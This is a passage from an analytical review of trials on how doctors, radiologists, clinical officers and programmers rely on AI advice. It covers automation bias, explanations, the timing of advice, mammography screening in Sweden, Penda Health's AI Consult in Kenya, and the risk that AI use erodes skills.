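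So wrong advice could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of training. Sánchez notes that the trial doesn't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or far worse. The trial also shares a weakness with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, since it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

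Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the output of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

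This result is encouraging for Williams-Ceci's idea of putting warnings about slanted autocomplete beside the suggestions, although the task was very different. A doctor can see from the traffic light which recommendation to doubt, but learns from a course only that some will be wrong.

However, the models behind the light may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. A doctor who sees a green light beside one of those shared mistakes could be worse off than a doctor with no light. We also don't know whether the doctors reasoned more carefully about the flagged cases or just followed the light.

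### A copilot that listens to the consultation

To find out how often advice leads doctors into a mistake, researchers need to know how often the doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate this. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A separate AI assistant listened to every consultation, updated a list of possible diagnoses, and suggested questions and physical examinations. The doctor could see the assistant's output in 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the assistant still ran, but its output was hidden from the doctor.

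The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. With the assistant, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The first diagnosis was also correct more often with the assistant (57% compared with 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), so they were likely to make many of these mistakes on their own. The difference between the two rates may reflect over-reliance on the assistant, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

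The study also reports how often doctors matched correct suggestions. If we treat every other consultation as one in which the assistant was right, we can compare the two:

| The assistant's leading suggestion | Doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis | Doctors who didn't see it gave the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

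Seeing a suggestion moved doctors towards it by about 18 points when it was right and 17 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the doctors benefited mainly because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. There is little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, although the numbers are too small to rule it out.

Doctors appeared to gain most from the assistant on the hardest cases and to do slightly worse with it on the easiest, but this pattern could result from how the researchers defined difficulty. They called a case hard if doctors without the assistant had got it wrong. Some cases would count as hard just because those doctors had been unlucky, and the assistant would then seem to help with them even if it did nothing. If the pattern is real, it matters because most consultations are easier than the cases studied.

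The doctors without the assistant also had no reference books or search engine, which makes the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Reasons beside the diagnosis

Explanations might help doctors tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone, and three other groups saw advice from GPT-4. One got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification, and the third got a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

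Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis alone. Neither of the other formats was significantly better than no advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

The separate results for right and wrong advice don't fully support that conclusion. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. When the AI listed five diagnoses, the table uses the top one.

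| GPT-4's advice | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Agreeing with correct advice meant being right, so the first two rows also show the radiologists' accuracy. When the advice was wrong, agreeing with it was an error, so accuracy could be at most about 70% with step-by-step reasoning and between 69% and 75% with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists rejected wrong advice more often with the reasoning than with the list of five, but not more often than with a diagnosis that came with almost no explanation.

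The step-by-step explanation's advantage over the plain diagnosis was that radiologists accepted correct advice more often. They accepted it 94% of the time even when the explanation contained mistakes. If they had been checking each step, we would expect a faulty one to have made some of them hesitate. They may have noticed the mistakes and agreed with the diagnosis for their own reasons, but this looks at least as much like persuasion as like checking.

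Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also improved its advice. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases in that format, in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and in 13 when it gave a list, counting only the top diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but disappeared when they looked only at cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were 94% accurate with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and 77.6% in the control group. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases in which nearly all the advice must have been right, so we can't learn much from them about how radiologists handle GPT-4's errors.

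The evidence on wrong advice is thin for the same reason. GPT-4 made only four mistakes when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a diagnosis alone and seven in the top entry of its list, and the mistakes weren't all on the same cases. The list may have done badly because its mistakes were unusually tempting. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. That is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

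### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Earlier research outside medicine was less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

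The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted more of the right advice and no more of the wrong advice. This might be because, as specialists, they could recognise a bad diagnosis without the explanation. It might also be luck, since the advice was wrong in so few cases.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the mixed results, arguing that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn by being right. An explanation reduced over-reliance when it made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

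Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to work out a diagnosis. If checking the AI's explanation takes four minutes, the doctor saves only a minute and may well accept the answer without checking. If checking takes 20 seconds, most doctors would probably do it. In an easy case, the doctor can reach a diagnosis in 20 seconds anyway, so the explanation adds little.

For an answer to be easy to check, a wrong answer must also produce an explanation that looks wrong. A line drawn through a maze meets this requirement because a wrong route runs into a wall, but many written explanations don't. Suppose a model diagnoses a parasitic cyst in the liver, and its explanation is that the scan shows smaller cysts inside a large one. A radiologist can look for the smaller cysts and reject the explanation if they aren't there. But if the explanation is that the patient's age and pain are consistent with a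 parasite, it may be true even though the diagnosis is wrong, because they are also consistent with many other conditions. To judge that explanation, the radiologist has to consider those conditions, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis.

Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this difference may explain why AI has helped more reliably with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked region with little effort, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. The review also warns that a system may generate its explanation after the answer, without describing how it reached that answer. A radiologist could then find every stated reason convincing without learning whether the system had relied on something irrelevant.

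This account also fits the success of Ivie's labels for code, which programmers could understand at a glance. But explaining the software's marks can't help clinicians find a cancer it hasn't marked.

### AI in the Swedish screening programme

The strongest evidence that radiologists can work well with AI comes from a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Half the women, chosen at random, had their mammograms read with AI. The rest had theirs read by two radiologists, which is the standard procedure in Europe.

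*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

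The trial tracked cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. If radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI when it flagged nothing, as the ten British readers seemed to, the AI group should have had more of these cancers. It had slightly fewer, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit its designers had set in advance. AI may still have caused some radiologists to miss cancers they would have found alone, but if so, it helped find at least about as many others.

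These results don't contradict the reader study by Dratsch and colleagues, because the radiologists used AI in a very different way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three roles for AI in screening: it can replace one of two radiologists, sort the mammograms by risk, or advise a radiologist who is making a decision. The Swedish trial combined the second and third, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain:

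1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total.
2. The radiologist first read the images without the AI's marks.
3. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then turned on marks around any suspicious areas and looked again.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or sent a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

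In the reader study, radiologists had to choose a category and the AI suggested one, so they could accept it without further work. In Sweden, the AI marked places to look, and radiologists saw the marks only after examining the images themselves, so they could easily check a wrong mark against the judgement they had just made. Correct marks could also help. On one woman's mammogram, the AI circled a small mass, and further tests found a 5 mm cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

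The participants, the stakes and the AI's errors also differed. The 16 Swedish radiologists were deciding about real patients. Most had more than five years' experience and read over 5,000 mammograms a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The AI's mistakes occurred naturally, rather than the AI being set to be wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

The radiologists weren't entirely independent of the AI, though. They could see from the start when the AI had given a mammogram a low risk score. They were also told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the AI's finding was obviously false. That was roughly 530 women, in a group where radiologists recalled 1,110 overall. For those women, recall was the default and the radiologist could veto it. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* would class this role as contributing to the AI's decision.

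For a woman with cancer, it matters little who decided, as long as someone found it. But the trial counted cancers and recalls, so we can't tell from its results how often radiologists rejected a wrong mark. Sánchez adds that it didn't measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. We also can't tell which part of the procedure produced the gain, because the risk scores, delayed marks and recall rule were introduced together. A trial could test whether the delay helps radiologists catch the AI's mistakes by showing some of them the marks from the start and making others wait.

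## Should the assistant speak first or check afterwards?

The Swedish radiologists examined each mammogram before they turned on the AI's marks. Software can also show its answer at the start, or stay silent unless it finds a likely mistake. For a doctor seeing a child with a fever, the three orders would work like this:

- **AI first:** The software proposes a diagnosis and the doctor reviews it. This saves time and can bring up a possibility before the doctor has settled on something else.
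- **AI second:** The doctor writes down a diagnosis, sees the software's, and then keeps or changes their own. This protects the doctor's independent judgement and gives them something to compare the advice with.
- **AI as a safety net:** The doctor works as usual while the software reads the notes, and it interrupts only if it finds a likely error. This protects the doctor's attention and leaves them leading the consultation.

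Each order also has a weakness. With AI first, the doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis without forming a view. With AI second, the decision takes longer, and people may defend an answer because they have already given it. With a safety net, the doctor may take silence as approval when the software has missed the problem.

### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. Hospitals used versions of it before AI, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions for AI advice with 199 people recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements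 and gave short explanations. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, and one of them added a confidence level when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs hid the suggestion until the person clicked a button, gave a first answer, or waited 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

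| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing the wrong suggestion. But overall accuracy barely changed, so on these averages people must have done about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that giving an answer first works better than waiting or clicking a button.

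Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated forcing designs as more complex than ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on five-point scales), but the difference in how much people wanted to use them (3.62 compared with 3.78) was not significant. This only partly supports their claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Higher ratings for liking and trust were more clearly associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the design users say they prefer could therefore choose one that makes them over-rely on the AI.

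The forcing designs may also have helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got both ingredients right 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing mainly benefits the first group is mixed.

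### A first or a second opinion

Doctors may not behave like online workers choosing substitutes for rice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared using AI first with using it second among 70 American doctors. Eric Horvitz, who designed LookOut's thresholds in the 1990s, was one of the researchers. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

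In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered with their usual resources, such as search engines and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs. After that, they kept or revised their answers. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

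Doctors scored 85% on average with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% without AI. The 75% comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI's answers. These doctors knew they would get to answer again, so they may have tried less hard than they would have alone.

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (1.1 to 16). Those parts of the answer affect a patient most, so this is evidence against always making doctors commit to an answer before they see advice.

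However, the AI's second opinion was not very independent. The researchers compared a sample of the AI's analyses with the diagnoses doctors wrote before seeing any AI advice. In the AI-second group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from doctors in the other group in only 3% of cases. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but that answer was already in its input. The doctors may therefore have received less new information than they would have from an independent opinion.

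A designer could fix this by giving the AI only the case at first, then adding the doctor's answer for comparison. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their trial may understate how well the AI can work when it goes second.

Although this second opinion was imperfect, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it.

### How an accurate AI changes the comparison

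The AI alone scored 87% on average, slightly but not significantly higher than either group of doctors who used it. When an AI is this accurate, anything that makes doctors follow it more often will tend to raise their scores, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 20 cases, and one of them is right each time. If the AI answers first, the doctor ends up with its answer in 16 cases, compared with 12 if the doctor commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. In either order, the doctor is as likely to follow the AI when it is wrong as when it is right.

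| | Correct answers with AI first | Correct answers with AI second |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right in 15 of the 20 cases | 13 | 11 |
| The AI is right in 5 of the 20 cases | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, when the AI goes second, the doctor rejects two of its five mistakes instead of one, but also rejects three more of its correct answers. This order looks worse even though it protects against the AI's mistakes, as its designers intended. In the second row, the same behaviour makes this order look better.

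The overall score is the right measure for a hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses from a particular AI on similar cases. It doesn't show which order helps doctors notice the AI's errors. To find that out, researchers would have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, as Buçinca and colleagues did. A good design would make doctors more likely to follow the AI when it is right than when it is wrong, rather than just changing how often they follow it.

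### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, one clinical officer said her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

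In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sent a patient's record to an OpenAI model and returned advice. At first, clinical officers had to press a button to use it. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some staff saved it for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case seemed familiar. This is efficient if they are right about which cases are easy, but they won't ask for help with a case they have misjudged and feel confident about.

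Clinical officers also often asked for advice without using it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinical officers had pressed the button. The advice changed nothing in 62% of them. The reviewers found safety concerns in the original notes of 547 visits, and the AI's advice led clinical officers to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The reviewers also judged 115 of the AI's responses harmful, and the final notes reflected 67 of them (58%).

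The clinical officers therefore seem to have followed bad advice more readily than good advice. But when the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. In such a case, the clinical officer had made the mistake before asking, and the AI failed to correct it. The 58% figure probably overstates how often the AI misled them.

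Penda released a new version in January 2025 that runs in the background of every visit. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software checks what they have entered so far and shows one of three signals:

- **Green:** a tick that means the software has found no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell that marks a moderate concern, which the clinical officer can open or ignore.
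- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious safety problem, which the clinical officer must acknowledge before continuing. They can still leave the decision unchanged.

The safety net resembles AI second in that the clinical officer usually enters a decision before the software comments on it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda added the green tick because people were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. Penda also made the software more lenient about missing details of a patient's history, because people would have learned to ignore red alerts if there were too many.

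A yellow alert appeared while Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high, and she listened and heard a sound that can indicate a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri told NPR that she would have missed it on any other day. She also said about half of the tool's recommendations were helpful and the rest were seldom wrong.

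### Fewer errors, after some coaching

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinical officers to see the alerts. For the others, the software also ran but hid its output. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

Clinical officers who saw the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about six fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100 visits). By the same figures, the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult.

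These results are encouraging but don't prove that patients' care improved as much. The panel saw only the written record, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

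At first, 35–40% of visits at Penda ended with at least one red alert unresolved, both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group that couldn't. Forcing clinical officers to acknowledge a warning had done little to make them act on it.

Penda then asked respected colleagues to explain the tool and coach individuals. It also told clinical officers how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with that of their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% among those who didn't. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group before this campaign, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower during it. Penda had also made the software faster in the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole change.

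The campaign created a different problem for anyone who wants clinical officers to use their own judgement, because an officer can get a perfect score by obeying every red alert, including the wrong ones. The score is useful only if red alerts are usually right, and it doesn't show whether an officer weighs each alert or always complies.

The colours were informative, as the panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. But about a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error, in the panel's view. Someone who reads green as "this treatment is correct" would be making an error of omission, like a radiologist who trusts an unmarked mammogram.

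### The randomised trial

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the alerts and 51 without them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

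Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment may have reversed the result because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other, so if its patients did worse for unrelated reasons, the raw figures would make AI look worse. NPR reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the AI group's failure rate was slightly higher before adjustment.

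Since the confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures, but it didn't rule out a modest benefit either. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and clinical officers with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, notes and treatment plans. But the trial found no clear difference on several specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly and diagnosing high blood pressure.

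The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the clinical officers did about them:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 91.8%; neutral: 4.0%; somewhat or clearly not: 4.2% |
| Did the clinical officer follow it? | Fully: 19.5%; partly: 57.3%; not at all: 23.2% |
| Was the clinical officer's response justified? | Yes: 28.4%; no: 71.6% |

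The physicians judged 716 responses unjustified, but clinical officers ignored only 232 alerts completely. So in at least 484 of the unjustified responses, the clinical officer had followed the advice at least in part. Because nearly all the advice was sound, in most of these the officer probably made one recommended change and left out another. For example, an officer might add a missing diagnosis but not order the test that should go with it.

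Some of these judgements may be too harsh, because a clinical officer may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had refused it, and not written that down. The totals also don't show how people responded to the 42 alerts that the physicians considered unsafe or inappropriate, so some of those responses may have been over-reliance. But 42 alerts are too few to account for 716 unjustified responses, so the main failure was under-reliance.

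These clinical officers had all the formal authority that a safety net is meant to protect. They could accept, change or disregard every suggestion, and the trial included no incentives to comply. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, told the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that AI could fit into clinical work without undermining clinicians' autonomy, and the trial supports this. But that autonomy also allowed clinical officers to leave serious problems only partly fixed, which is a poor result for patients even though a person made the final decision.

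Designs that make people more doubtful of AI would not help here. Committing to a diagnosis first may keep a radiologist from being misled by a wrong mark, but the clinical officers had already entered their decisions when the alerts arrived, and that may have made them less willing to change them. A busy clinical officer might benefit more from an alert that lists each unfinished step and prompts for a brief reason for skipping it. Reviewers could also use the reason to tell whether the officer had considered and rejected the advice or had just closed the pop-up. Agweyu and colleagues did not test such a design.

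## Does using an assistant erode the skill needed to overrule it?

The clinical officers in Nairobi were free to reject any alert, but that freedom is useful only to someone who can tell when the software is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to weaken this ability in the people who supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched for problems.

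In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand every day stay quick and accurate and remember how the plant behaves. When a computer takes over, they lose this practice but still have to step in if the computer fails. Because something unusual has happened, stepping in takes more skill than ordinary work did, and the operators' skills have declined. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, which later generations would never do. More reliable systems give their operators less practice, so the best systems may need the most spending on training.

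Two predictions follow from her argument, and they need separate evidence. One is deskilling, in which people lose a skill because they don't practice it enough unaided. The other concerns skill formation, in which people gain a skill they didn't have before. An assistant could leave an experienced doctor's ability intact and still prevent a trainee from acquiring it.

### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

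The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

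In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), as Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary and critique of the study. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma or cancer were 31% lower.

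A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the fall in detection, because something else that changed at the same time could have caused it. A stronger study would also follow similar clinics without AI over the same months to see whether detection fell there too.

Several other things may well have changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Allan Tucker says the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to AI. If staff sent the patients most likely to have adenomas to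 the rooms with AI, doctors in the other rooms would have had fewer to find.

The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%. Men were more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised detection and can't explain the fall.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for those 734 colonoscopies, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. Their own performance may have dropped so far that AI couldn't make up the difference, or the workload or mix of patients may have reduced detection whether or not AI was used. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

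If the doctors did get worse, earlier trials may have overstated how much AI helps. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, suggests that some doctors in such trials may have done worse without AI because they were using it on other patients. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking how each trial was designed.

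### Doctors who showed no loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

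| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 people) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 people) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they were tested without it. Similarly, a driver used to a reversing camera might forget to look round in a car without one, but start doing so again within a week. Osmani also doubts that doctors with some 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they had changed their habits.

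The Norwegian results don't rule out some loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. For the inexperienced doctors, the third phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the third phase.

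A three-year study at a single Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring, because detection without AI did not decline. The centre put AI in half of its rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to do well, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

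However, a detection rate can hide changes in what doctors find, because it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways the matching did not account for. But if the letter is right, the doctors had kept their skill and the software was distracting them from using it.

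Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill over a few years. They provide little evidence about the next generation that concerned Bainbridge, because experienced doctors learned the work without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

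### Learning a new programming library

Experiments on skill formation are easier to run than experiments on skill erosion, because researchers can give people a task they have never done before. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' coding experience, who had never used the Python library Trio. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as downloading a file while still responding to the user.

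Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the second, they wrote code to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could read their code and write a complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

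The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is fairly large (Cohen's d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

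The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI encountered more errors, a median of three compared with one for those with it. Fixing many of those errors required understanding how Trio works. The explanation fits Bainbridge's argument well, but it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

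| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
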